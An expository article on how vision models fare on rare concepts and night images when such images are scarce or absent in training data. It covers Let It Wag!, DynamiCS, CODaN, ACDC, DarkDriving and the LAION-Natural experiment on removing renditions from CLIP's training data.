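Udandarao and colleagues tested 40 CLIP models on Let It Wag! and on ImageNet. Two years later, *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same two tests to judge DynamiCS, a method that shows a model more images of rare kinds during training. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these models. The networks range from ViT-B/16, with about 150 million parameters, to ViT-bigG/14, with 2.5 billion.

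| Year | Training data | Network | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CC-12M | ViT-B/16 | 37.39 | 11.49 |
| 2024 | LAION-400M | ViT-B/16 | 67.02 | 39.13 |
| 2024 | OpenAI's own data | ViT-L/14 | 75.54 | 45.31 |
| 2024 | LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 80.09 | 63.54 |
| 2024 | DataComp, filtered | ViT-H/14 | 83.44 | 71.91 |
| 2026 | LAION-400M with DynamiCS | ViT-B/16 | 67.5 | 45.5 |
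| 2026 | DataComp, filtered, with DynamiCS | ViT-B/16 | 72.6 | 52.0 |

Every model did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The 2024 paper reports drops of up to 20 points, but many drops in its list of scores are larger, including 30 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The gap is smaller for the strongest models and under 12 points for the best one. Among the larger networks, Let It Wag! scores rose by about 1.6 points for each extra point on ImageNet.

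The 2026 scores are lower than the best 2024 scores because Liang and colleagues used small networks and little computing power. Their ViT-B/16 model trained on LAION-400M needed about 3% of the computing time of the 2024 model of the same size. It gained 6 points on Let It Wag! but hardly improved on ImageNet.

Models with similar ImageNet scores can differ widely on rare objects. Liang and colleagues list two other ViT-B/16 models, HQ-CLIP and MetaCLIP-400M, which score 70.6% and 70.8% on ImageNet but 38.2% and 46.5% on Let It Wag!. All these figures are for CLIP-type models, so they don't show how well the vision-language models of 2026 recognise rare objects such as a Cassin's finch.

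### Rare, or merely difficult

The gap between the two tests does not prove that rarity causes the errors. Telling one finch from another would be hard even with plenty of examples, and photographers and websites may mislabel uncommon birds more often than dogs. If rare concepts are also harder or worse labelled, accuracy would rise with frequency even if frequency had no effect.

Udandarao and colleagues found that the relation held whether they counted concepts from captions alone or from images alone. They also looked at a model trained on a version of LAION-400M without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Its accuracy was much lower but still rose with frequency, so near copies of the test images do not account for the pattern. The relation also held for models trained on 30 million computer-generated images, in which the mix of concepts differs from that of the web.

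Only the last of these checks addresses whether rare concepts are also hard to learn. If a concept is rare on the web but common in the generated images, and the model trained on those images recognises it well, the concept was not too hard to learn. But the researchers do not report how many concepts went from rare to common in this way. Checking the labels of Let It Wag! by hand removes some errors from the test, though confirming that an image shows a Cassin's finch takes more expertise than confirming that it shows a ladle.

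DynamiCS provides better evidence, because Liang and colleagues changed how often a model saw rare images and kept the test images the same. They sorted the training images into 50,000 clusters of similar pictures, then merged those that were nearly alike. If cᵢ is the number of images in cluster i and T is the number of images to show the model in one pass through the data, then the number drawn from that cluster is

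Sᵢ = T × cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α

Each cluster contributes in proportion to its size when α = 1, as in ordinary random sampling, and all clusters contribute equally when α = 0. Liang and colleagues chose α = 0.2, so a cluster of a million images contributes about four times as many images as a cluster of a thousand (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4). The method repeats images from small clusters where necessary and draws a new selection from large clusters on each pass.

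With the same amount of training on LAION-400M, the change raised accuracy on Let It Wag! from 31.9% with random sampling to 42.1%. ImageNet accuracy rose about half as much, from 59.8% to 65.0%. In separate tests on DataComp, the fresh selections alone added less than a point on Let It Wag!, while rebalancing the clusters alone added 8.2 points. In shorter training runs, accuracy on Let It Wag! was 20.2% with α = 0.2, 13.4% with α = 1, and 5.1% with α = 2, which favours large clusters even more than random sampling does.

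The finches were as hard to tell apart after the change as before, and their captions were no better, so at least part of the low accuracy on rare concepts must come from how seldom the model saw them. On the filtered DataComp images, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 65.2% on a test of bird species but fell from 83.7% to 74.7% on a test of car models.

The same experiment could show whether a model does worse on night images because they are rare in its training set. Researchers would show the model those images more often during training, then test it on a fixed set of night photographs. DynamiCS itself might not show night images more often, because it clusters images by overall visual similarity. City skylines after dark may well form a separate cluster, but a photo of a dimly lit colander could be grouped with other colanders.

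### Why light is harder to count than objects

Counting night images by their captions works only if people mention that it was night. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, use the term *reporting bias* for the habit of leaving out what seems obvious or irrelevant. Someone who posts a picture from a stadium is more likely to write that they are at the game than how many people are standing there. Kamath and colleagues studied words for position, time, number and negation, not lighting, but the same habit probably applies. Few people would caption a picture "my daughter on the beach in daylight". They may mention night more often, because it is less usual, but a caption such as "happy birthday, Dad" doesn't indicate how the room was lit.

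Searching captions for words also produces false hits. Kamath and colleagues searched the captions of LAION-2B, a dataset of about two billion images, for number words and found them in 8.8%. They inspected 100 of these examples and estimated that only 1.7% of all captions gave the number of something visible in the picture. A search for "night" would also return night cream and advertisements for Saturday night concerts. Inspecting a sample corrects the count for false hits, but it does not find night photographs whose captions never mention night.

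Better captions could help. The instructions used for two newer datasets led to two to three times as many mentions of number and position as COCO's own instructions did for the same COCO photographs. Annotators would presumably describe the light if asked, but having them do so for 400 million images is impractical.

Taggers have a different weakness. RAM++ has to recognise an object before it can count it, and objects are harder to recognise in the dark. Suppose it finds four in five of the colanders in bright pictures but only one in five in dark ones. It would then count 23 of the 116 night images of colanders, and fewer still if the caption also had to mention a colander. Colanders at night would look rarer than they are, and such combinations are the ones that matter for a test of night vision. RAM++ is also the tagger that Wiedemer and colleagues found unreliable for style.

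A tagger also works from a fixed list of tags, so adding "night" means running the tagger over every image again. Tagging LAION-400M took Udandarao and colleagues 2,070 hours of computing, or nearly three months on a single graphics processor. A classifier trained to recognise only night images might be more accurate, and researchers have trained similar classifiers for drawings and other renditions.

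### Counting combinations

Even a perfect count of night images would not show how often each object appears at night. Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts only one at a time and left combinations as an open problem.

The number of matching captions falls quickly as a description becomes more specific. In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched 10 million captions from DataComp. They found 333 that contained both "man" and "newspaper", but only 6 of these indicated whether the man was real or a statue. Of the 219 captions that contained "bear" and "river", only 2 indicated whether the bear was inside or outside the river. Zhao and colleagues consider this scarcity one reason CLIP struggles with fine distinctions.

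The figures reflect what captions mention more than what pictures show. A photograph of a man with a newspaper shows either a real man or a statue, but the caption may not specify which. Likewise, every colander was photographed in some kind of light, whether or not the caption mentions it. If a caption search for "colander" and "night" found two examples, the dataset could still contain more.

Caption counts can still predict errors. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often pairs of words occur together in the captions of LAION-400M, relative to how often they would if the words were unrelated. Their measure is *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

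PMI = log [p(A, B) / (p(A) × p(B))]

Here p(A) and p(B) are the frequencies of the two words, and p(A, B) is the frequency of the pair. If colanders and night were unrelated, the expected number of night images of colanders would be 116. If there were only 12, the ratio of actual to expected images would be about a tenth and the PMI about −2.3, using natural logarithms. A low PMI means the pairing is unusual, even when both words are common.

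Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. When they repeated the test on real images, pasting a small picture of a second object into each photograph, the gap was 10 points. On the generated images, the gap was only slightly smaller for larger models, falling from 14.8 points for the smallest model to 13.4 for the largest.

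This seems to contradict Wiedemer and colleagues, who found that CLIP did about as well on object combinations missing from its training data as on familiar ones, but the two studies measured different things. Wiedemer and colleagues called a combination new if no training image contained all of its objects, so a photograph of a dog, a bench, a kite and a bicycle could be new even if every pair of those objects was familiar. They also used only real photographs, which seldom contain very odd pairings, while Qu and Xie looked for such pairings. Qu and Xie's generated images may also have been harder to recognise for reasons other than the pairing.

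Neither study varied the lighting. Qu and Xie's result suggests that a model may have trouble with a colander at night even if it has seen many colanders and many night scenes. But darkness, unlike a second object, changes how the colander itself looks, so we can't estimate the size of the effect from the 14 points.

### What a random sample can rule out

The most direct way to look for night images is to have people check a random sample of the dataset. This avoids both tagger errors and captions that omit night, but a sample can't show that a large dataset has no night images.

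Suppose people inspect 3,000 random images and find none taken at night. If the true share of night images is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^3,000. This probability equals 5% when p ≈ 0.001, so the share of night images is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of images inspected. In LAION-400M, a share of 0.1% would still be about 400,000 night images.

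Larger samples lower the limit slowly. Reducing it to one in a million, or about 400 images in the whole dataset, would take a sample of 3 million images with no night images in it. If the dataset contained only one night image, people would have to look at 95% of the dataset, or some 390 million images, to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Showing that a corpus contains night images takes far less work, because one clear example is enough. At the rate found among consumer photographs in 2007 (28 in 10,000), a sample of 3,000 would contain about eight night images, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 4,500.

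For a particular object, it is more efficient to search for the object first and then sample the results. If LAION-400M has 41,000 images of colanders and a random 3,000 of them include none taken at night, the same 0.1% limit works out to about 41 night images. But that limit covers only the images that the search found, and a search that relies on a tagger is most likely to miss colanders in the dark.

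## Training only on daytime images and testing at night

Researchers who want a model that has never learned from night images can train it only on a small set of daytime pictures that they have checked by eye. At three seconds per picture, one person can check 10,000 in a little over eight hours, which would be impossible with 390 million. Checking every picture lets the researchers confirm that night images are absent instead of inferring it from captions or tags.

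*Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior* (Lengyel, Garg and colleagues, 2021) introduced Common Objects Day and Night (CODaN), a dataset for testing models at night after training them only on daytime images. "Domain adaptation" means fitting a model to a new kind of image, and "zero-shot" means that the model gets no images of that kind before the test, not even unlabelled ones.

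### The images in CODaN

CODaN draws on three older collections: ImageNet, COCO and ExDark, the low-light collection by Loh and Chan. It has ten classes of common objects, such as cars. The published release, *CODaN* (2023), contains 15,500 images, cropped so that each shows objects from only one class.

| Part | Images | Images per class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training, day | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Validation, day | 500 | 50 |
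| Test, day | 2,500 | 250 |
| Test, night | 2,500 | 250 |

The 2021 paper gives 300 images per class for each test set instead of 250.

Lengyel and colleagues do not state a rule for separating day from night, such as a clock time, height of the sun or brightness threshold. The sorting matters because a set of images chosen without regard to light can include low-light ones. At the 0.23% low-light share that Loh and Chan report for COCO, 10,000 images would include about 23.

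ExDark gives no rule for which images count as night. Loh and Chan found most of its images by searching photo websites for words such as "dark" and "nighttime", and added frames from films. Their collection also includes twilight and daytime scenes, so some of the night images CODaN takes from ExDark may not show night.

### Accuracy by day and at night

Lengyel and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small 18-layer image network, on the daytime images and tested it on both test sets. They don't mention training it on other data first. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would get 10% right.

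| Training on CODaN's daytime images | Day test | Night test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged colours | 79.0 | 36.0 |
| Random changes to brightness, contrast, hue and saturation | 80.4 | 48.3 |
| The same random changes, with the W layer described below | 81.5 | 59.7 |

With unchanged colours, accuracy was 43 points lower at night than by day. The lack of night images in training may not explain the whole gap. CODaN's night pictures show different objects from its day pictures, and the night objects may be smaller, partly hidden or too dark to recognise. EgoNight, by contrast, is a paired test set, whose makers filmed the same routes by day and at night.

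Comparing the table's rows with each other is safer because they all use the same night test images. Random colour changes during training added 12 points at night and hardly any by day. The W layer added another 11. So at least 24 of the 43 points came from what the model had learned, and the network recovered them without training on any night images.

The W layer rests on a simple piece of physics. The light that reaches a camera from a matte surface is roughly the light falling on the surface multiplied by the share it reflects. An ordinary edge detector measures how much brightness changes from one point to the next, and this difference shrinks as the light fades. The W layer divides the difference by the brightness itself:

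W_x = E_x / E

Here E is the brightness at a point and E_x is its rate of change across the picture. If the light falls to a tenth of its original level, so do E and E_x, and the edge between a cup and a table keeps its strength. The full version treats vertical changes and changes in colour in the same way. It assumes a single, even light source and no shiny surfaces. Those assumptions are far from true of a street full of headlights, but the method still helped. Simply rescaling each image's pixel values to a standard range lowered accuracy to about 42% at night and 63% by day.

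Some of the remaining gap would probably persist even if the model trained on night images. In their paper on *NOD*, a dataset for detecting objects at night, Morawski, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that training detectors on suitable low-light images does not remove the gap. They also found extreme low light much harder for detectors than moderate low light. They define low light as extreme when darkness alone hides most of an object's edges and other distinctive points.

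### When dusk counts as day

A daytime training set is sure to exclude night and dim light only if its time-of-day labels are correct. A master's thesis by Cech (2021) shows images in the driving dataset BDD100K that are labeled with the wrong time of day. If 1% of CODaN's training images were really taken at dusk, each class would have about ten of them. A model trained on those images would have higher night accuracy than one trained without any dim images.

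Daytime images in the night test set would also raise the night score. If a tenth of the night images showed day, and the model recognised them as well as other daytime images, an overall night accuracy of 48.3% would combine 80.4% on those images with 44.7% on the true night images. Both kinds of error make the gap look smaller than it is, so they can't explain why CODaN's gap is so large.

### Daytime driving models on night streets

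Driving researchers run a similar test with street scenes. They usually train on Cityscapes, which has 2,975 daytime street images with a label for every pixel, and test on night images from Dark Zurich or ACDC. In the experiment by Lengyel and colleagues, the standard model had a mean intersection over union of 30.6% on Dark Zurich, and the W layer raised this to 34.5%. On a smaller set called Nighttime Driving, the score rose from 34.1% to 41.6%.

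These scores can't be expressed as a share of the day-night gap. A daytime score on Cityscapes would use images from the same collection as the training images, whereas Dark Zurich's images come from other drives with another camera. A model could therefore score lower on images from those drives even if they were taken in daylight.

In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) extended the test to bad weather. They labelled 1,006 night images and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow, all recorded in Switzerland. They kept only stretches of video in which the condition was intense, and recorded only one condition at a time. They split the night images into 400 for training, 106 for validation and 500 for testing, with no geographical overlap.

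A model trained on Cityscapes scored 38.0% on ACDC, averaged over all four conditions. At least four methods that also trained on ACDC images, but without their labels, scored lower, between 32.7% and 37.7%. Another such method, FDA, scored 45.7%. A low score therefore does not show that the test conditions were missing from a model's training data, since some models that had trained on images of those conditions did worse than one that had not.

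Whether a driving model was trained only on daytime images can also depend on which part of a dataset was used. According to Sakaridis and colleagues, 40% of the BDD100K images for object detection were taken at night, but only 3% of the images with a label for every pixel were.

### Labelling what people can barely see

Annotators need to know what is in a dark image before anyone can score a model on it. ACDC's annotators labelled each night image in two stages, first on its own and then with a daytime picture of the same place, as Sakaridis and colleagues did for Dark Zurich. The researchers got the daytime pictures by driving each route again in clear weather and matching the two drives by GPS. In the second stage, the annotators could also consult the night video and correct earlier mistakes.

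The daytime picture helps annotators label buildings and pavements, but not a cyclist who was there only at night. The video may show the cyclist more clearly a moment earlier or later. Regions that remain unclear after both stages get no label and do not affect the score. The work took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 3,300 hours for the night images alone.

ACDC also includes a mask for each image that marks every pixel whose label changed between the stages. These pixels count as unreadable, although some may have changed only because the annotator corrected a slip. An ordinary score penalizes wrong answers in unreadable regions as much as anywhere else. With the mask, researchers can also use a score that rewards a model for low confidence in unreadable regions and high confidence in readable ones. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic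 Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019), which introduced Dark Zurich, reports that a model can get better results on images with unreadable regions by withholding some of its answers.

### Learning from darkened daytime pictures

Another way to prepare a model for night without night images is to darken daytime ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity Min-Max*, combined this with a method for making the model ignore the change. If I is a daytime image, D(I) its darkened copy and F(I) the list of numbers with which the model represents it, they aim for

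max over F, min over D: similarity of F(I) and F(D(I))

Luo and colleagues first hold the model F fixed and train the darkening program D to make copies that F represents as differently as possible from the originals. They then fix D and train F to represent each original and its darkened copy alike. Without limits, D could turn every image black, so they restrict it to smooth darkening curves at a chosen exposure. They also train F to give the right answers, which keeps it from giving every image the same representation.

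Their method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CODaN's night images from 53.3% to 65.9%. They do not report its daytime accuracy, but if it was about 80%, as in the 2021 experiment, the method closed a little under half of the gap between day and night. On Dark Zurich, the score rose from 30.6% to 40.2%, close to the 42.5% that an earlier method reached using real twilight images of the city.

A much simpler way of darkening images did nearly as well on CODaN. Luo and colleagues replaced the trained program with a fixed gamma curve, which raises each pixel's brightness (on a scale from 0 to 1) to the same power, and accuracy was 64.0%. They chose the power after several trials and report the best result, so this figure somewhat overstates how well the simple method works. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from pairing bright and dark copies rather than from finding the hardest kind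 of darkness.

In *TorchAdapt*, Hashmi, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that adjusts an image before a vision model receives it. They used ImageNet pictures and darkened copies. The add-on learned to adjust both versions so that a pretrained network, which the researchers left unchanged, would represent them like the original bright picture. A gamma curve again worked best for darkening the pictures, ahead of the program from *Similarity Min-Max*.

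In most of their low-light tests, Hashmi and colleagues also trained the models on low-light images. For example, they trained an object detector on 5,891 ExDark images and tested it on others, and the add-on raised its score from 78.8 to 80.1. These results show that the add-on is useful, but not whether it helps a model that has never trained on real low-light images.

Hashmi and colleagues trained a face detector only on WIDER FACE, whose images they class as well lit, and tested it on night pictures from DARK FACE. The standard detector scored 16.1 in mean average precision, a measure that penalises both missed faces and false alarms. *Similarity Min-Max* scored 25.7, and a newer method, DAI-Net, scored 28.0. Adding TorchAdapt to DAI-Net raised the score to 31.9. There is no matching daytime score, so it is unknown how much of the gap between day and night performance TorchAdapt closed.

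### The same road to within centimetres

Dark Zurich's corresponding day and night images can be taken metres apart. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced this distance to centimetres in *DarkDriving* by using a closed 69-acre test field. A self-driving car followed the same paths by day and at night, locating itself with a laser scanner and a detailed map, while other cars stood in fixed positions. A program matched images taken within 5 cm of each other, and four people then removed pairs that were badly aligned or in which something had moved. This left 9,538 pairs, with boxes drawn around the cars.

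Wang and colleagues tested YOLOv11, a detector already trained on COCO, on the night images. They then trained it further on DarkDriving's daytime images and tested it again. They also tested both versions on night images brightened by SNR-Aware, an enhancement program trained on DarkDriving's day and night pairs. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1. A detected box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough.

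| Detector | Original night images | Brightened night images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on COCO | 0.316 | 0.363 |
| Trained on COCO, then on DarkDriving by day | 0.166 | 0.550 |

Extra daytime training nearly halved the detector's score on the original night images. The detector may have lost some of the ability to handle poor light that it had gained from COCO's more varied pictures. Brightening the night images more than tripled the same detector's score. The detector itself had not trained on night images, so the gain suggests that many of the dark pictures still contained enough information to find the cars.

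The way Wang and colleagues split their data weakens that conclusion. They divided the image pairs within each sequence at random, giving 5,906 pairs for training and 3,632 for testing in total. The car moved at roughly 9 miles per hour and took six pictures a second at night, so successive frames were about 70 cm apart, and many test images must have close neighbours in the training set. The other cars did not move within a sequence, so SNR-Aware could have learned their positions from the training images and drawn them into the test images. ACDC's geographical split rules this out. Wang and colleagues also tested SNR-Aware on night images from the driving dataset nuScenes, after training it further on artificially darkened nuScenes pictures. The method raised a camera-based 3D detector's score only from 0.134 to 0.148.

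Wang and colleagues give no detection score for the daytime images, so readers cannot calculate how much of the day-night gap the brightening closed. The pairs would make this easy to measure.

### Networks with earlier training

Many of these experiments start from a *pretrained* network, one already trained on a large general collection of images. This reduces the need for labelled data but weakens the claim that the model has never learned from night images.

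| Experiment | Earlier training | Training for the task | Night test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lengyel and colleagues, objects | None described | CODaN by day | CODaN |
| Luo and colleagues, objects | None described | CODaN by day, with darkened copies | CODaN |
| Lengyel and colleagues, streets | ImageNet | Cityscapes | Dark Zurich |
| Luo and colleagues, streets | Probably ImageNet | Cityscapes, with darkened copies | Dark Zurich |
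| Hashmi and colleagues, faces | Pretrained network used to train the add-on | WIDER FACE | DARK FACE |
| Wang and colleagues, cars | COCO | DarkDriving by day | DarkDriving |

Luo and colleagues do not say what data their street model was first trained on, but the model has the same design and starting score as the ImageNet-trained model in the 2021 experiment.

A network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen some low-light images. By Loh and Chan's count, the 2012 training set has about 255 of them, or 0.02%, which may be too few to matter much. The network could also have learned from some of CODaN's night test images, with their labels, because Loh and Chan took some of ExDark's pictures from ImageNet and COCO, and CODaN took pictures from ExDark. Anyone who uses CODaN to test a model on conditions missing from its training data should therefore train the network from scratch, even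 though its daytime accuracy will probably be lower.

Newer methods depend on earlier training even more. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) describes a system for robots that relights dark camera images before a detector processes them. The system starts with an image generator of 4 billion parameters and trains only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.8% of that number. The system's training images are synthetic, but most of the generator's ability to handle light comes from earlier training on other data. Success at night would therefore be weak evidence of what a model can learn from daytime images alone.

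### From small models to web-scale ones

CODaN's training set is about 1/40,000 the size of LAION-400M and has only ten classes. Its 32-point gap for a network trained with random colour changes is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a large model would lose if its training data contained no night images. A larger and more varied collection might teach a model to rely on shape, which often remains visible in the dark. Similarly, the CLIP models that Kempf and colleagues trained did better on sketches after learning from other drawn styles.

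Results from the small models are more informative about causes. They show that a lack of suitable training can produce a large night-time gap, and that changing the daytime images can remove much of it. The same could be true of a web-scale model, but its training data almost certainly include night images, so a gap of the same size could have a different cause, such as night images being rare in that data or hard to read.

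A direct test would require training two large models, one on a web-scale dataset and one on the same dataset without its night images, and testing both on the same night photographs. Researchers have removed drawings and other renditions from a web-scale dataset in this way to create LAION-Natural. To do the same for night images, they would first need a reliable way to identify them.

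## Removing a whole kind of image from web-scale data: LAION-Natural

LAION-Natural grew out of an attempt to explain why CLIP recognises drawings so well. Models trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches of the same kinds of object, while CLIP does much better. One possible reason is that CLIP's training data contain the test sketches or very similar pictures. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* by removing such pictures from the training data and training CLIP again.

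### Removing the pictures closest to the test images

The researchers started from LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M with near duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training images. To compare pictures, they used an existing CLIP model, which represents each picture as a list of numbers. The similarity s of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is 1 for identical pictures and decreases as they differ more in content or style.

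For each test image t, they looked up the most similar picture z in ImageNet's training set. They then removed every LAION image x for which

s(t, x) > s(t, z)

For example, if the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, every LAION image with a similarity to that sketch above 0.6 was removed. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test images than ImageNet is.

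They applied the rule to ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and four test sets of photographs. The table gives the retrained models' accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without images close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
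| Without images close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without images close to any of the six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Accuracy on sketches fell by only about 5 points. Based on the trend among models trained only on ImageNet, a model that gets 68% of the photographs right should get about 14% of the sketches right. Trained without the close matches, CLIP got 44.8%, about 30 points more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches were not the main reason for CLIP's success, and that it had learned features that carry over to new kinds of image because its training data was large and varied.

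### The renditions that remained

The similarity rule removes a sketch of a dog if it resembles a test sketch closely enough, but it leaves most other sketches in place. The 2023 paper acknowledges this and adds that removing a whole style would require a nearly perfect classifier, and that it is unclear where a style ends. For instance, a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph might count as a sketch.

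By 2024, Mayilvahanan and colleagues had built such a classifier. They ran it on the training set in the last row of the table and found that at least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or about 12 million, were still renditions. With a less strict setting, the share was 11.8%, or 22 million. In one of the pruned sets, the similarity rule had removed 2.4 million clear renditions but left 13.3 million.

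The earlier experiment had therefore dealt with sample contamination but not domain contamination. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP may have combined what it learned from the remaining images, recognising a sketch of a dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, though they say this needs further analysis. Either way, the 2023 result cannot show how CLIP would do on renditions if its training data contained none.

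### Labelling 19,000 images

To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a training set without renditions, which meant deciding what a rendition is. They based the decision on texture and sorted images into three classes:

- *Natural* images are photographs, or realistic computer graphics, that keep their fine texture.
- *Renditions* are drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture.
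- *Ambiguous* images have elements of both, such as collages, or of neither. Images that consist mainly of text also belong here.

A handbook had rules for many of the borderline cases. A photograph with a watermark is natural, and a tattoo is ambiguous if much of the hand or back is visible. A blurry or grainy photograph is natural only if its texture is still visible. That last rule might exclude dark, noisy photographs from the natural class, so LAION-Natural may contain a smaller share of night images than LAION does, though the researchers did not count them.

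One of the researchers labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M by checking labels suggested by a rough classifier, 25 images at a time. The rate was 750 to 1,000 images an hour, which implies a total of 19 to 25 hours. Of these images, 13,000 were for training the classifiers, 3,000 for choosing their settings (the validation set) and 3,000 for testing them. Two more of the researchers later relabelled the test images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

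### Choosing a strict threshold

Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared several classifiers, all built on a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. They chose one to identify natural images and another to identify renditions. Each classifier gives every image a confidence score, and the researchers had to choose the minimum score for an image to count as natural or as a rendition.

Raising the threshold usually increases *precision*, the share of the selected images that belong to the class, but lowers *recall*, the share of the class that the classifier selects. To keep the wrong images out, the researchers set each threshold at the point where precision on the validation set reached 98%.

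| Classifier | Precision, validation | Precision, test | Recall, validation | Recall, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images | 98% | 95% | 41% | 44% |
| Renditions | 98% | 98% | 35% | 41% |

An image counted as ambiguous if the two classifiers disagreed about it. At these thresholds, 57 million images (28% of LAION-200M) were classified as natural and became LAION-Natural. Another 16 million (8%) became LAION-Rendition. The remaining 64% went unused. Judging by the recall, this included more than half of the genuine photographs. Such losses would be too large for a small dataset, but 57 million images are still enough to train a CLIP model.

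### Cleaning the test sets

The test sets also mixed natural images with renditions. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the researchers labelled by hand, 22 were natural and 119 ambiguous. Of 1,000 from the painting section of DomainNet, the collection from which Kempf and colleagues took their drawn styles, 101 were natural and 104 ambiguous. A model that knows only photographs can classify such images correctly without being able to recognise renditions.

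Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on the test sets too. This reduced ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to about 15,800 and ImageNet-Sketch from 50,900 to 34,600. The strict threshold also discarded many genuine renditions, and those that remain are probably the least like photographs, so the cleaned tests may be somewhat harder than renditions in general for a model trained on photographs.

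### Accuracy with and without renditions

The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and, as a control, on a random sample of LAION-200M with the same number of images. They also made mixed sets by replacing 13 or 16 million images in LAION-Natural with images from LAION-Rendition. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of photographs and seven of renditions.

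| Training set (57 million images) | Estimated renditions | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-Natural | Few | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 4.5–7.9 million | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixed, 13 million replaced | 13 million | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Mixed, 16 million replaced | 16 million | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The LAION-Natural model, trained without renditions, was less than half as accurate on them as the control. It did slightly better than the control on photographs, so it had not become worse in general. The gap on renditions was smaller on the original test sets, where the LAION-Natural model scored 22.0% and the control 40.7%, because those sets included stray photographs.

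Besides containing renditions, the random sample differs from LAION-Natural in having many ambiguous images and perhaps a different mix of objects. The mixed sets give a cleaner comparison because they are LAION-Natural with some images replaced by clear renditions. Training on them instead of LAION-Natural more than doubled accuracy on renditions. The random sample did almost as well as the first mixed set, though it has far fewer clear renditions, which suggests that ambiguous images help too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect ambiguous images that combine natural and rendition styles to help, but did not test this.

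The result also explains most of the surprising 30-point difference from 2023. When CLIP models are trained on LAION-Natural, the relation between their accuracy on photographs and on sketches is much closer to that of ImageNet models than it is for other CLIP models. The other CLIP models' advantage therefore depended largely on the renditions in their training data.

The researchers repeated the comparison with 4, 16, 30 and 45 million images. On most rendition tests, the model trained without renditions reached about 40% of the control's accuracy at every size. They infer that the same holds for larger datasets. The steady ratio is good evidence for that, although the largest set was much smaller than LAION-400M.

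### How many renditions a model needs

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the share of renditions in the training set while keeping the total number of images fixed. A mixture gave the best combined accuracy on natural images and renditions, and the best range of ratios was the same for training sets of different sizes. The paper is inconsistent about that range. The main text gives one to three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image.

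They also kept the number of natural images fixed and added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A small number of renditions also helped more than a much larger number of extra natural images. In the table above, the first 13 million renditions raised accuracy by 23 points, and the next 3 million raised it by only 1.3. If night images work the same way, the first ones added to a dataset would help much more than later ones, and a web-scale dataset with a small share of them might already have most of the benefit.

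### What 98% precision leaves behind

At 98% precision, 2% of the images picked out do not belong, which is about 1.1 million in a set of 57 million. At the 95% precision measured on the test set, the number is about 2.8 million.

Both figures probably overstate the number of ambiguous and rendition images that got through, because the validation and test sets contain equal numbers of natural, ambiguous and rendition images, while natural images are more common in LAION-200M. On the test set, the classifier found 440 of the 1,000 natural images and, at 95% precision, must have let in about 23 of the 2,000 others, or 1.2%. At a less strict setting, the classifiers label 61% of LAION-200M as natural. If that share is right, the classifier would pick out 268 natural images (44% of 610) and between 4 and 5 others (1.2% of 390) from every 1,000. Those others would make up 1.7% of the result, or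 just under a million images.

The same calculation with the validation figures gives about 0.4 million. If only 49% of LAION-200M is natural, as in the 19,000 labelled images, the test figures give 1.5 million. Some of these misclassified images would be ambiguous, such as collages, rather than clear renditions, and the second classifier would have caught others.

Even by the lower figures, renditions are not strictly absent from LAION-Natural. A million images is nearly as many as ImageNet's whole training set. But renditions are much rarer than in an unfiltered sample, and the researchers can put a rough upper limit on how many remain. That is a stronger claim than a count of zero from a caption search, but weaker than the one CODaN's makers could make by looking at all 10,000 of their training images.

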